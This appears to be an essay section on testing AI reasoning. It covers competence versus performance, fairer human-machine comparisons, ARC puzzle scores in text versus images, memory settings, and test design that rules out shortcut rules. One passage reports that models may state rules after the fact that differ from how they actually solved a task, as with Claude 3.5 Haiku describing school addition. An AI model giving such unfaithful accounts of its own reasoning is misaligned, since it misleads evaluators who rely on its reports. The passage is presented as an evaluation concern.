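### What a system knows and what it manages to show

Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its competence and what it does its performance. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines too often ignore the difference. English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed" although they know the right form. Babies let go of their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on something. They know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Similarly, patients with apraxia can understand actions they can no longer perform.

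Making allowances for physical limitations can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

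Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for us to see can make an image program call a cat a dog. When researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program made the cat look more like a dog to people too.
- Give people the machine's limits. One program labelled a pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", but it could only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such lists agreed with the program more often than chance would explain.
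- Fit the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly can't. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, until researchers used patches chosen to suit the programs. Then they showed the same sudden drop.

Even with all these allowances, one failure remained. In a study that Firestone describes, nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. Firestone concluded that this was probably a deep difference from people. Not all machines fail in this way, however. In the 2025 study, o3 solved 83 per cent of the "same and different" puzzles in text, compared with 68 per cent for people, although it solved only 27 per cent when they were presented as images.

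Performance largely explains that gap between text and images. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, and Gemini did so four times as often. Beger and colleagues found signs of misreading, such as the wrong grid size or a shape slightly out of place, in 49 to 77 per cent of the models' answers. o3 got 5.6 per cent of the image grids right without computer code and 29.2 per cent with it, probably because the code helped it read the picture.

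Some puzzles also require much more writing than others. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row, and o3 came within 8 points of people on these, even with images. "Clean up" puzzles require the solver to copy out nearly the whole grid, and o3 trailed people by 66 points on them. Punctuation affected scores too. Claude's score in text without code rose from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent when the researchers accepted grids with brackets or commas they hadn't asked for.

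Memory had a much larger effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent depended on similar help. At the highest reasoning effort, it scored 98.6 per cent with the help and 62.7 per cent without it, when it could carry forward only its own notes.

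ARC Prize now reports both scores. It thinks a truly general intelligence should manage with notes alone, and that identical conditions make it easier to compare models from different companies. But the score with memory is a fairer test of whether a model has understood a game, because the people who played the games kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot everything except their notes after each move would probably also do badly, even if they were able to grasp the rules.

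### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

The 2025 results depend on the assumption that the models used the rules they stated. To check this, the researchers compared each rule with the grid that came with it. The two matched in more than 90 per cent of cases, and in 98 per cent for o3 in text.

Comparing a model's stated rule with its grid is most informative when the grid is wrong. If the model states an odd rule and produces exactly the wrong grid that the rule implies, it very likely used that rule or a similar one. A correct grid is much weaker evidence, because the intended rule and a shortcut often produce the same grid. A model may also find the answer first and then make up a rule to fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition after adding in a quite different way.

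The rules also changed between runs, so a stated rule describes one attempt at best. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tests, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 per cent of the cases they could compare.

A more direct check would use new grids where the stated and intended rules give different answers. After Claude explained that it had picked the most thinly spread colour, the researchers could show it a pile with a solid, mostly uncovered shape at the bottom. If Claude picked a thinner shape from higher up, it had meant what it wrote, but if it picked the bottom one, it had probably understood the pile and described it badly.

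### What a good test varies

Suppose a machine reads descriptions of three cups and has to answer whether the red one is between the two blue ones, which are at (0,0) and (6,0). The machine might have the right rule, or it might answer yes whenever the red cup is near the midpoint, as the toy energy function did. It might also answer yes whenever the red cup is closer to each blue cup than the blue cups are to each other, or whenever the description mentions the red cup second.

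| Red cup | Between | Near the midpoint | Closer to each | Mentioned second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At (3,0), mentioned second | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At (1,0), mentioned second | yes | no | yes | yes |
| At (3,4), mentioned second | no | no | yes | yes |
| At (3,0), mentioned last | yes | yes | yes | no |

More scenes like the first would not distinguish any of these rules, but the other three scenes are enough to catch all the wrong ones. An examiner therefore does better to list rival rules and write a scene that each would get wrong than to add similar scenes. The list will never be complete, for the same reason that a keystone for people may not work for machines, so it also helps to vary features that shouldn't matter, such as the colours and heights of the cups. Any change in the answers then points to a rival rule the examiner hadn't thought of.

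Those changes guard against false passes, but to avoid false failures the examiner has to keep the scene the same and change how the machine receives it and gives its answer. The machine could get a photograph instead of coordinates, or point to a cup instead of writing a sentence. If it succeeds in one format and fails in another, it can apply the rule but has trouble reading the scene or answering in the other format.

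Varying a model's reasoning effort helps to show why it makes mistakes. When o3 moved from low to medium effort without using code, its score with text rose from 68.3 to 77.1 per cent, so some of its earlier mistakes came from stopping too soon. With images, its score stayed at about 6 per cent after the same increase, because reasoning for longer about a misread grid doesn't correct the reading.
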